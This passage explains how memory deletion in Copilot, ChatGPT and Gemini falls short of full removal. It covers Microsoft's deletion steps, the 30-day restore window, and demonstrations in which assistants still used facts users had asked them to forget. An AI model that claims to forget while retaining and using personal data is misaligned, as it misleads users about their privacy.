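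In Copilot, deleting a saved memory doesn't delete what the assistant inferred from past chats. Microsoft (2026) tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete the saved memory and then either turn off personalisation from chat history or contact an administrator. If they turn the setting back on within 30 days, the inferred memories return. On some work accounts, Microsoft says, turning the setting off also deletes memories Copilot made from the user's work content, but that removes far more than the entries from one document.

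Ohrimenko found similar problems by using the products. ChatGPT still used a fact in the next exchange after being asked to forget it. Copilot mentioned a fact after Ohrimenko had deleted the saved memory and asked Copilot to forget it, because the fact was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the prompts that mentioned Paris left replies from which a reader could infer the location. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

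A company can't rely on each employee to complete these steps before 30 June. Microsoft lets administrators search and delete users' Copilot memories, but the audit log doesn't record memory actions.
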